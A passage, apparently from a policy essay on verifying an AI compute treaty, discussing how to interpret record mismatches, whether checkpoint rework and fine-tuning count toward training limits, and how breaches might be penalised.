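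*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, and that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Engineers still have good reason to assume a determined opponent when they design the taps and the secure audit environment. But when a mismatch occurs, B should judge which explanation the evidence supports and not assume guilt merely because it would be more dangerous.

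### Questions for the treaty's text

Even if both sides accept every record, they may disagree about whether A broke the treaty. Suppose A noticed 20 chip faults during its run and went back to the previous checkpoint each time. With checkpoints about three and a half hours apart, A would have repeated around 35 hours of work, or 1% of the run. If A used its full allowance on new data, the run was 1% over a limit that covers every operation the chips perform, but it complied if repeated work doesn't count.

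The 22 extra days raise a similar question on a larger scale. A might admit to the training but call it fine-tuning of a finished model, which may or may not count towards the treaty's limit. The records also can't show whether A's government knew what the company was doing, or whether that should matter.

They also cannot determine the penalty. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. In the Moscow case, the Court of Arbitration for Sport found that the manipulation "could hardly be more serious", but imposed restrictions for two years instead of the four WADA had requested.
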